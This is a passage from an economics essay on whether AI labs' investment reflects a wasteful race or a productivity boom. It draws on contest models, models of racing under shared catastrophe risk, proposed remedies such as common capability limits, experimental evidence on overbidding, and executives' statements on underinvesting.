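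Over-investment of this kind also costs society less than the amount of excess spending, because most of the excess dollars still produce something, and the first few produce nearly a dollar each. When the firms spend three times the best amount for society, the loss is $56 billion, or 18% of the total spent. When they spend 1.5 times that amount, the loss is only about $5 billion, or 3%. So if the BIS baseline is right, the main reason to worry is probably the risk of a damaging bust, which this example leaves out.

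### How much the prize grows

It's hard to say how large *m* is for AI. If a 1% price cut brings 2% more usage, doubling the amount of AI sold raises revenue by 41%, as in the example. But Demirer and colleagues estimated that a 1% price cut brings companies selling access to open models only about 1.1% more usage, including any taken from competitors. If the whole market responded that weakly, doubling usage would raise revenue by less than 7%, and labs would mostly be competing for market share.

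But that estimate covers short-run changes in the price of existing models. Much of the investment goes towards models that can do work earlier models couldn't, which brings in new customers without any price cut, so the long-run value of *m* is probably much higher.

The prize could also stop growing. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that large-scale automation might leave AI companies with too small a consumer market. Workers spend much of their pay, so if that income goes instead to AI owners who reinvest it, consumer spending shrinks as a share of the economy. Firms then have less reason to automate the next task. In one of the model's scenarios, economic growth rises at first but eventually falls below its historical rate of 2% a year. According to the BIS annual report, this depends on how much AI profits rely on consumers, which nobody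 knows yet.

### What the firms' accounts leave out

Competition can benefit users by lowering prices even when the prize barely grows. For example, users kept most of the gain from the steep fall in the price of GPT-4-level quality, and firms' accounts show that gain only as lost revenue. But users' gains count in favor of the race only to the extent that the extra spending caused them. If cheaper chips and better algorithms would have lowered prices anyway, the last $100 billion of investment contributed little to those gains.

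A data-center race is also less wasteful than a contest in which the whole budget disappears, because a losing firm can reuse its chips or rent them out. But chips are easiest to reuse when one firm struggles while demand for AI is strong. In an industry-wide bust, when the BIS expects fire sales, there would be too few customers for the chips.

In *AI speculative boom*, Johnson and Novelli (2025) distinguish booms that build something useful, such as Britain's railways in the mid-19th century, from those that don't. The Taipei Times (2026) points out that the fiber-optic cables of the dotcom boom later carried broadband, and that server capacity that looked excessive in 2001 was essential by 2005. It also notes that investors funded that boom mainly with equity, so its collapse never threatened the wider financial system.

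AI chips will lose their value faster than cables. If they lose about a third of it each year, chips left idle for four years would be worth about a fifth of their original price. Buildings and power connections last much longer, so how much a bust would waste depends partly on how much of the money went to chips.

Knowledge lasts even longer, and when a lab's discovery spreads, others benefit without paying and the lab's lead gets shorter. Both effects weaken the argument that labs spend too much on research. They do little to weaken the same argument about data centers, because building a second identical data center produces little new knowledge.

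Some of the spending isn't a cost to society, because firms competing for scarce chips bid up the price, and the increase becomes profit for chip makers. Aldasoro and colleagues find that higher prices account for a large part of the recent rise in exports of AI-related goods. In the growing-prize example, the sector gains 57 cents from the last dollar spent. If 30 cents of that dollar were extra profit for suppliers, the real cost would be 70 cents, and the waste would be 13 cents instead of 43. A government might still care about the extra profit, since the suppliers are often in other countries. Higher profits also encourage suppliers to build more factories, which use real resources.

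Some costs to society are missing too, including pollution from generating the electricity and any added risk that AI itself causes a catastrophe.

### The same spending without a race

Wachter and Wachter explain the investment boom without any contest. They treat the AI sector as a single investor that maximizes its own value, so no firm in their model can gain at another's expense. The sector's output is

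*z*^(1−*α*) × *K*^*α*,

where *z* is productivity, *K* is capital and *α* measures how much output depends on capital. The sector invests until one more dollar of capital is expected to produce just enough to cover its depreciation and the return that investors require. The ideal amount of capital is then proportional to productivity. If a technological advance suddenly makes AI 2.7 times as productive, firms need 2.7 times as much capital, and investment surges while they catch up.

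Wachter and Wachter apply this reasoning in reverse. They assume that the last dollar invested just breaks even, and calculate that an advance by a factor of about 2.7 would justify the spending expected for 2027.

A rough calculation gives almost the same number. Suppose equipment wears out at 28% a year and the $155 billion invested in 2022 only replaced what wore out. The companies would then have had about $554 billion of capital. If the whole rise in spending happened in one year, investing $1,090 billion would bring the total to $1,489 billion after depreciation, or 2.7 times as much. Slower depreciation would imply a smaller increase.

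If nothing else changes, an advance of this size adds 5 percentage points to GDP growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for a 50% chance of another equally large advance in each of two years. Across their scenarios, AI adds up to 58 percentage points to growth and makes up between 8% and 39% of the economy. Even the low end is far above Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, though he made that estimate before most of AI's recent progress.

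Wachter and Wachter call their break-even assumption conservative because firms might expect to do better than break even. But in a contest, a firm can break even on its last dollar of investment while that dollar adds only 57 cents to the sector's revenue. Investment is then weaker evidence of how productive firms expect AI to become.

If the race makes 2027 investment 1.5 times what it would otherwise be, the implied advance in the rough calculation falls from a factor of 2.7 to about 2. If the race triples investment, the implied advance falls to about 1.4. A race could therefore account for much of the boom, but even then investors would be expecting AI to become substantially more productive. The two explanations are compatible, because firms won't compete for a prize unless they expect it to be large.

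### Evidence that would tell a race from a boom

One possible test is whether rivals' share prices fall when a firm announces a large investment, as they should if the investment mostly takes business from them. A rise would be weaker evidence against a race than a fall would be for one, because investors might read the announcement as a sign that demand for AI is strong.

Sector-wide revenue would be more informative than each company's own accounts, which could look equally healthy with or without a race. If investors require a 10% return and chips lose a third of their value each year, a dollar of new chips has to earn its owner about 43 cents in the first year, after running costs. Without a race, the sector's income should rise by the same 43 cents. In the growing-prize contest, it would rise by only about 25 cents, because the other 18 cents or so would come from rivals. The test would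 work best over several years, since data centers take time to build and fill.

High prices for computing power are consistent with both explanations. Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, attributes the rising cost of computing to a race for scarce chips and energy, according to TechNode Global, but a productivity boom would also raise it. Idle chips would be better evidence of a race. A firm that keeps ordering chips while the ones it owns sit unused is probably trying to get ahead of its rivals, although it might just be preparing for growth.

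A bust also wouldn't show whether the race had produced too much investment. In Wachter and Wachter's model, there is a one-in-four chance that neither of the two further advances arrives, and firms that had counted on one would be disappointed even if they had never raced.

The clearest evidence might come after one firm wins the race. Chia expects the investment race to slow if that happens, or if investors stop believing in the race and charge more for financing. In a contest, the losers should cut their spending once one firm has a secure lead, even if AI is as productive as ever. In Wachter and Wachter's model, total investment would stay the same, because it makes no difference which firm owns the data centers.

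## Spending when rivals share a risk of catastrophe

A race could also cause a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone. Formal models of this problem go back to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up for speed.

Suppose two equal labs compete for a $100 billion prize. Either can finish sooner by skipping its safety tests, but if the winner skipped them, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. If both run the tests, each has an even chance of winning, worth $50 billion. If only one skips them, it is certain to win, which is worth $70 billion given the risk, and its rival gets nothing. If both skip them, each expects $35 billion. Each lab does better by skipping the tests whatever its rival does, so both skip them, and each expects $15 billion less than if both had run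 them.

Now suppose the chance of disaster is 60%. A lab that skips the tests alone expects only $40 billion, so if its rival tests, it does better to test too. But if its rival skips the tests, it gets nothing by testing and expects $20 billion by skipping them as well. Both labs testing and both labs skipping are now equilibria. Each lab now skips the tests only if it expects its rival to, whereas with the smaller danger it would skip them even if its rival tested.

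### How much of the speed comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research, which is roughly what a training budget pays for. Each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research, while safety research always gets 5%.

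The hazard rate of a catastrophe rises with the models' capability and with the speed of progress, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of all three. If the labs delay, they reach each dangerous level of capability with more safety knowledge but spend longer at that level, and in Gan's baseline the extra knowledge matters more than the extra time.

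Finishing first helps a lab win the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 7.8%, so a lab a year ahead of two rivals tied with each other wins the prize 55% of the time.

If one of three racing labs delays by a month, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff to discounting. Its chance of winning also falls by about 5%, from 33.3% to 31.7%. The prize makes up half of its expected payoff, so this lowers that payoff by another 2.5%. The lab will accept the delay only if its own slower research raises everyone's chance of survival by at least 2.75%. Its research causes a third of the total hazard, so a month's delay by all three labs would have to raise the chance of survival by about 8.3%.

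If a common rule slows every lab equally, no lab loses ground to a rival, so delay is worthwhile as long as each month of it raises the chance of survival by more than 0.25%. The table also shows the cases where only one of the two causes of racing is present.

| | Survival gain needed to justify a month's delay | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
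| Race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, but each lab counts all the hazard it causes | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the prize for speed lowers it by 63 points, so by this measure the contest accounts for 91% of the difference. But if the labs first take into account all the hazard they cause, the risk drops to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39% of the difference.

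The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it causes acts as though every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning, were three times as large. The average over the two orders is 65%, which is probably the fairest single figure, though no one number can fully separate causes that interact.

The common rule maximizes the labs' joint value, which leaves out what customers gain from better models and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe.

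### What the model takes as given

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than predicting them. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the value of a head start so that they choose to do so. Gan therefore attributes whatever discounting and the shared hazard can't explain to the contest, even if labs actually race because they enjoy leading the field or fear a foreign government.

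Labs might also race because they think the danger is small. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 69% of the difference when Gan removes it first, 20% when it is removed second, and 44% on average. The model cannot be fitted if the chance is below about 11.8%, because labs would then put more than half their compute into research even without a prize for speed. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the risk are 5–10%. Gan argues that the chance should be higher during a full-speed takeoff than in general, but a lab whose leaders share the researchers' view could race even without the contest.

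The fit also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month at a given level of capability is then so dangerous that slowing down slightly can do more harm than good. A lab whose rivals put half their compute into research would choose either to almost stop or to go as fast as possible. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start instead of refitting it, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put the maximum share of their compute, 95%, into research.

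These results also depend on the discount rate, which Gan sets at 3% a year. At the 10% used in earlier examples, even labs under a common rule would delay only if each month raised survival by at least 0.83%, and labs with no prize for speed would require 2.5%. Judging from the table, removing the contest first would then account for roughly 70% of the difference, instead of 91%.

The 69-month figure also depends on labs buying chips at the same rate however little they train. Their computing power doubles every six months, so by the end each lab has nearly 3,000 times as much as at the start. Even 0.06% of that is more than three times what a racing lab devotes to research on the first day. It isn't obvious who would pay for the chips while AI systems were improving so slowly, and the model leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs.

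### More labs, or richer ones

In the main version of Gan's model, each lab puts a larger share of its compute into capability research as more labs enter. The share is 11% with two labs, 50% with three and the maximum of 95% with four. It rises because each lab has one more rival to take business from and is responsible for a smaller part of the total hazard. In a Tullock contest with *r* = 1, by contrast, each lab spends less when another enters.

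That version assumes that adding a lab doesn't increase the total hazard if every lab keeps its previous pace. If each lab's research instead stays as dangerous when another lab enters, research shares can fall as labs are added. Total risk still rises with each added lab in the cases Gan calculated, which go up to five labs.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and a catastrophe becomes more likely if one of them reaches AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size.

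Above that size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an ordinary contest, such a firm would drop out, but here dropping out doesn't protect it from a disaster its rival causes. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and cautious entry by a public developer can each help in some environments.

### Does a shared loss cancel out?

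Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, goes further and argues that the size of the disaster doesn't affect the decision to pre-empt. Suppose deploying an AGI costs $10 billion and the AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first lab to deploy gains $60 billion and the second gets nothing. If it isn't, each lab loses $100 billion.

The first lab expects to lose $30 billion (30 − 50 − 10), and the second expects to lose $50 billion. Both would rather be first, even though being first loses money. If the disaster cost each lab $1 trillion, the expected losses would be $480 billion and $500 billion, and being first would still be better by $20 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is the same for both labs, so it cancels out when a lab compares being first with being second.

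Tan calls the range of prizes for which labs deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the $100 billion case, it runs from $20 billion to $120 billion. A costlier disaster widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize at which labs pre-empt each other.

The cancellation relies on the strong assumption that if a lab holds back, its rival will deploy an equally risky system on the same day. But the rival might also hold back, in which case neither lab gains or loses anything. Deploying first is then better only if the chance that the rival will deploy is above 60% when the disaster costs $100 billion, or above 96% when it costs $1 trillion. The size of the disaster therefore matters unless the rival is certain to deploy.

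The cost of a disaster can affect whether a lab deploys an AGI first, even if its rival is certain to deploy. In Tan's model, more research time makes an AGI safer. If the rival would deploy only after a year, in which the chance of safety rose to 60%, holding back would cost the lab an expected $40 billion if a disaster cost $100 billion, and $400 billion if it cost $1 trillion. The lab would still deploy first if the disaster cost $100 billion, but not if it cost $1 trillion.

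The claim therefore fits the last days of a race better than a decision to fund a training run a year earlier. Tan makes a similar distinction when discussing Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who find that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. They model labs deciding whether to race, while Tan assumes the race is already under way.

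When one lab's system is safer than another's, the cost of the disaster also matters again. If a lab thinks its system is ten percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's, going first is worth an extra $10 billion when the disaster costs $100 billion, and an extra $100 billion when it costs $1 trillion. The labs that worry most about catastrophe may then be the most eager to go first. By the same formula, a lab that thought its rival's system was safer would have a reason to wait.

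### When labs can see each other stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei also preferred a joint pause but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to introduce a model in which two firms advance the technological frontier at the same speed, each until it decides to stop for good. Advancing the frontier risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits, but using existing technology is safe.

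The race can't continue forever if the danger eventually outweighs the gain from advancing and each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At some point, a firm would gain nothing by going further, even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and do the same.

This limit isn't necessarily safe. In one of their examples, if their unit of time is read as a year, the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. A firm's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year, and when the firms are level, the prospect of taking market share adds another 50%. Without competition for market share, both firms would stop after about a year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. With it, the frontier advances for between 1.9 and 3.5 years, and the chance of disaster is between 44% and 78%. In the equilibrium they calculate, both firms continue for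 the full 3.5 years.

A firm that stops first loses business to a rival that hasn't noticed yet, and the danger continues in the meantime. If firms are slow enough to detect a rival's stop, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. In the paper's numerical example, though, news of a stop would have to take at least 15 times as long to arrive, on average, as the disaster. The required delay is shorter if the danger is smaller or the firms are less patient, but slow news alone seems a weak explanation for why firms would never stop. When detection is fast, the firms overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

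Distrust can also keep firms racing, if each thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. Suppose news takes twice as long to arrive, on average, as the disaster. The formulas in Fudenberg and Koh then imply that if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9%, both race to disaster in every equilibrium. Between 9% and 17%, they may either stop at once or race forever. Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows. These percentages are low because the assumed danger is extreme, which makes even a small chance of a safe outcome worth a lot.

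Faster detection can also backfire. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, both may agree to stop together when detection is slow. As detection gets faster, each is more tempted to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when detection is much faster.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets labs slow down and speed up again, as real labs can, and adds a safety threshold that advances over time. The frontier is dangerous whenever it is above the threshold, even during a pause. In the main analysis, racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, pacing is the only equilibrium when it's high, and both are possible in between. If safety advances at half the labs' top speed and racing together would raise profits by 20% a year, both labs do better by pacing once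 the effective hazard exceeds 10% a year. Pacing is harder when labs hide internal models until release, because a lab can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### Four remedies compared

The table shows how several remedies work in Gan's baseline.

| | Compute for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 50% | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% at the other two | 57% |
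| Every lab spends 25% of its compute on safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common limit that delays the finish by at most a year | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common limit with no restriction on delay | 0.06% | 6% |
| Every lab shares its findings at once | 0.06% | 6% |

One lab's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common limit would. The other two labs slow down somewhat, but they still compete with each other. If the prize were smaller, they might speed up when a rival slowed slightly.

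A common limit works because it slows the labs without changing who is ahead. The labs in Gan's model are identical, so the limit can't increase spending by encouraging a weaker lab, as a cap can in an all-pay auction. But each lab would gain by secretly breaking the limit, so Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge wouldn't hold. This conclusion depends on labs choosing one research share for the whole period. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, labs watch and respond to each other, so a pledge can be self-enforcing if the danger is great enough.

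Sharing every finding immediately removes both causes of the race, because no lab can get ahead and each bears in full the hazard its research adds to. In practice, releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too. Gan also considers only the danger of misalignment, so the result doesn't cover misuse of published models.

Audits help if they lead labs to do more safety research, but labs respond to the lower risk by racing faster. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, labs raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. If they kept the same pace, it would fall to 63%.

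Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. A lab would post a deposit before deployment and lose it if it deployed without a safety certificate. In the example with a $100 billion disaster, the deposit would have to be $200 billion to make the lab act in both labs' interests, and Tan accepts that no lab could post enough to cover a global catastrophe. Alternatively, the winner could give the loser about 45% of the prize. As in a tournament, the smaller gap between winning and losing would leave labs little reason to hurry, and no lab would need to post a large deposit.

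### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast labs develop AI. It suggests that governments may later want to make its steps law.

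Gan concludes that the audits won't slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Requiring them by law wouldn't change this. The audits could still reduce risk. If they raised every lab's safety share to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would be 54%, but it would be 4% if a common rule also limited speed.

Gan's model doesn't cover what audits might reveal. If outside auditors told labs promptly when a rival had slowed down, mutual restraint might be easier to sustain. The accord does little to create that kind of trust because it doesn't require companies to publish audit results. The signatories' agreement to meet regularly to set safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and an agreement to limit research would probably raise more.

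### Limits on capability

Two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to a common limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. These would change over time, and labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in a piece with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

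A limit that applied to every lab could still weaken the contest. In the earlier example of a lead worth $40 billion a year, a limit that let the follower catch up in three months instead of a year would cut each of the two labs' budgets from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. This works only if the limit lasts until the follower catches up and the labs can't get ahead in some other way.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested basing shared standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It covers the first stage of training but not reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through practice at tasks such as coding. In a reply on December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer offered to work on shared measures and published the company's own figures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected that perplexity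 misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A limit based on perplexity might therefore change what labs spend their training budgets on more than how much they spend.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives a rough idea of what such a limit could achieve. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% confidence interval 35–75%). If that also held for closed models, a perplexity cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. An 18-month takeoff would then last at most about 35 months, half as long as under Gan's common rule. Labs under a cap would also have more reason to improve their other methods, so the slowdown could easily be smaller.

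According to Kaplan, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt the common limits individually, so the plan depends on each lab trusting the others to comply. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helped competitors see where it stood, but he thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify this. To know whether a lab was about to break the limit, a rival would need to see the model still in training, which is harder to reveal than past results.

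## How well the models fit real spending

In an experiment, economists set the prize and the formula for winning, so they know the equilibrium budget exactly. In 1989, Millner and Pratt had pairs of people bid for $8 in a proportional contest with *r* = 1, where the equilibrium bid is a quarter of the prize, or $2. On average, the players bid significantly more. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) compared 30 such studies and found significant overbidding in 28. The median rate of overbidding was 72% above equilibrium, and the rates in those 28 studies ranged from 10% to 256%.

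If four AI labs overspent by 72% in a contest for $300 billion, each would spend $96.75 billion instead of $56.25 billion. Together they would spend $387 billion, $87 billion more than the prize. Players in several experiments did lose money on average.

Overbidding also tends to get worse as contests get larger. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, players bid 30% more than predicted in pairs, 61% more in groups of four and 230% more in groups of nine. At those rates, pairs together spent 65% of the prize, groups of four 121% and groups of nine 293%.

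The models are better at predicting the direction of change. Sheremeta (2018), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, reports that most of these predictions hold despite the overbidding. For example, players bid more for larger prizes and less in unequal contests. The models also predict that players bid less when they have more rivals, but in Lim and colleagues' experiment each player bid roughly a third of the prize whether there was one rival or eight. I'd therefore be cautious about the prediction that existing labs will cut their budgets when a new one enters.

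### Why people bid too much

Some overbidding is probably error. Sheremeta had groups of four compete for a prize of 120, for which the equilibrium bid is 22.5. Players who could bid up to 60 bid 29.3 on average, while those who could bid only up to 40 averaged 21. Both averages are close to what random bidding would produce (30 and 20), and players with more money had room to make larger mistakes.

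Overbidding also rose with players' available money across the 30 studies, but the shape of that relationship is less certain. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, a comment on the survey, Chowdhury and Moffatt point to an experiment in which overbidding rose and then fell as available money increased.

Labs can keep making spending mistakes because the mistakes cost them little. If three labs each spend the equilibrium $56.25 billion on a $300 billion prize, a fourth that spends twice as much still expects a profit of $7.5 billion. It can learn very little from a single win or loss about whether its budget was sensible.

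People also seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40% of players still paid to compete, and those who bid more for it also tended to bid more for real prizes. Some may have bid only because the experimenter asked them to or because they were confused. If winning is worth an extra *w* to every player, they all bid as though the prize were *V* + *w* rather than *V*. The pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72% of the prize to explain the median overbidding by itself.

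A third explanation is that players care about relative standing. Mago and colleagues estimated that 67% of players cared about earning more than their rivals. If each of four labs cares only about how far its profit exceeds the average for all four, spending another dollar lowers its own profit by a dollar but also lowers the average by 25 cents, so the dollar effectively costs 75 cents. Each lab then spends $75 billion instead of $56.25 billion, and together they spend the whole $300 billion. Posner's full dissipation can therefore occur even at *r* = 1 without anyone making a mistake.

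Two other explanations for overbidding do worse. Misjudging probabilities should make people bid too little in two-player contests, because people tend to overestimate small chances but they underestimate a 50% chance. Misjudging the opponent doesn't explain overbidding in these contests, because no bid above the equilibrium is a best response to any bid the opponent could make.

AI labs have finance departments, so they are less likely than players to choose budgets almost at random. Pride in winning seems more likely to carry over to AI labs. But two other findings suggest that labs could overspend less in some parts of AI. Players overbid less when they divide the prize in proportion to their bids, as labs partly do when they share a market. They also bid less when they have earned the money themselves, so a company that pays for training out of its profits might be more careful than one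 spending its investors' money.

Experiments on races give the theory less support. In *Racing with uncertainty* (2001), Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's multi-stage race. Tied players spent more near the finish, but players generally spent more as they progressed. Leaders didn't outspend followers unless the followers were far behind, and a widening gap didn't leave the leader unopposed. A later experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, fits the theory better, since players tried hardest when tied and leaders tried harder than followers. Because the experimental results are mixed, a lab's continued spending after it falls behind isn't strong evidence against the race models.

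### Drug companies and disk-drive makers

Companies rarely reveal what they spend on a particular line of research. For *Racing To Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson persuaded ten drug companies to share confidential records of individual research programs, spanning more than 17 years. Cockburn wrote in *Risk & Return* (1999), a collection from Britain's Office of Health Economics, that the ten companies accounted for about a quarter of the world's drug research.

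Cockburn and Henderson examined whether a company spent more on a type of drug when its rivals did. A scientific breakthrough could make every company spend more without any race, so they tracked the subjects of the 100 most-cited life-science papers each year. Companies' spending was only weakly correlated with their rivals', and the correlation disappeared once they accounted for these scientific opportunities. A company's own spending the year before was almost enough to predict its budget.

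They also found that when a company's competitors were 10% more productive than average, as measured by important patents per research dollar, the company itself was about 2% more productive. The companies seem to have learned from one another, whereas in a pure race a rival's discovery should leave less to find.

Cockburn and Henderson concluded that the most extreme forms of rent dissipation probably don't describe drug research well, but they didn't rule out strategic behavior. A proportional contest needn't produce any correlation between rivals' spending. Two equal labs barely respond to small changes in each other's budgets, and in a contest among four equal labs, each should cut its budget by about 33 cents when its rivals together spend another dollar. Only some models, such as the pay-as-you-go patent race, predict that a lab will spend faster when its rivals do. Cockburn and Henderson's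 study is evidence against that kind of race, but not against contests in general.

The drug study is also an imperfect guide to AI. Several drugs for the same illness can all make money. Drug companies usually keep research funding steady for three to five years, whereas leading AI labs' compute bills have been tripling or quadrupling every year. The study also covers only the search for new drugs, not clinical trials. Its finding about learning from rivals probably applies best to AI, since labs copy one another's ideas within months.

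Evidence from the disk drive industry gives more support to the race models. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner, 1997) found that manufacturers behind the leader innovated more. This held after allowing for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering or leaving the industry. It matches Reinganum's argument that incumbents have less reason to hurry, and Igami's later findings on the same industry.

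The effect was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers. By analogy, it might be weaker at Google and Meta, which use AI models in their own products, than at OpenAI or Anthropic. But Lerner's result on innovation doesn't show that followers had larger research budgets, because a follower can improve its product cheaply by copying the leader.

*Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which uses disk-drive data from 1977 to 1997, found that leaders kept their position in mature product generations, while small firms were more likely to sell their own innovations in new ones. If AI works similarly, a lab has the best chance of overtaking the leader when a new kind of model appears.

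Races may also be easier to find in computing than in medicine. *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?* (Thompson and Kuhn, 2017) found that patent races were common, particularly in information technology, and that winning one led firms to do more follow-on research. This suggests that winners keep investing, but AI labs mostly compete without patent protection.

### "The risk of underinvesting"

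On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) in July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and its subsidiary Google, whether the industry might soon have too many data centers. Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He added that any spare infrastructure would last a long time and have other uses.

Pichai was talking about more than training. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Alphabet made $13.2 billion of capital investments that quarter and spent $2.2 billion building AI models, twice as much as a year earlier.

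Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made a similar argument on the podcast Access in September 2025. He said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that there was a higher risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence, or AI smarter than people (Molla, *Zuckerberg*). Meta had committed at least $600 billion through 2028, although Fortune (2025) notes that this covers all its American data centers and business operations, including hiring.

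By August 2026, Zuckerberg was warning that delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He was arguing against regulation, so he had a reason to stress the dangers of delay.

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center. Yet Anthropic's plans also depend on keeping up with competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. This is weaker evidence than what companies spend, because they list every serious danger in such filings, partly for legal reasons.

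Mowshowitz also puts Anthropic's spending commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini (2026) gives a lower figure in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. With revenue at the third quarter's level of $16.8 billion per quarter, those sums equal about twelve and eight years of sales. They include computing power for customers as well as for training, but Anthropic clearly expects to become much larger.

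What would a company have to believe for Zuckerberg's gamble to make sense? Suppose it can spend an extra *C* now. With probability *q*, AI pays off early enough for the spending to matter, and the spending then raises the company's chance of winning a prize *V* by Δ. If AI doesn't pay off in time, the company recovers a share *k* of the money. The gamble is worthwhile if

*q*Δ*V* + (1 − *q*)*kC* > *C*.

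The table shows how large the prize must be if the company spends an extra $200 billion and this raises its chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

| Chance that AI pays off in time | Prize needed if the money is otherwise lost | Prize needed if half is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| 25% | $4 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| 50% | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

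At a 10% discount rate, a $4 trillion prize means an extra $400 billion of profit every year, forever. Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent about a quarter of that on generative AI in the year to June 2026. The gamble therefore depends on AI becoming far more valuable, but someone who expects AI to do a large share of the world's work could reasonably accept these numbers. The reuse Pichai describes also almost halves the required prize when success is unlikely.

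The basic contest model doesn't support the executive's claim that underinvesting is "dramatically" riskier than overinvesting. With four labs and a $300 billion prize, a lab that halves its equilibrium budget loses $4 billion of expected profit, and one that raises it by half loses $3.1 billion. If underinvesting were much riskier, the lab should already be spending more. Either something is limiting its spending, such as a shortage of chips, or the executive is thinking of a small chance of an enormous prize.

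Underinvesting can be the greater risk even for a company without rivals. If a monopolist loses three times as much profit from a missing data center as it wastes on an idle one, it should keep building until there is a 75% chance that it has enough. So executives' statements support the race explanation mainly when they mention falling behind, as Pichai did when he spoke of needing to be "at the front".

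### Other reasons to spend more

Companies may simply need more computing power to serve customers. Google's cloud revenue grew 82% in a year, which Pichai attributed to demand for AI infrastructure and services (*Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). But customer demand explains spending on data centers better than it explains training budgets, since Downing reported that most of Anthropic's compute bill goes to research.

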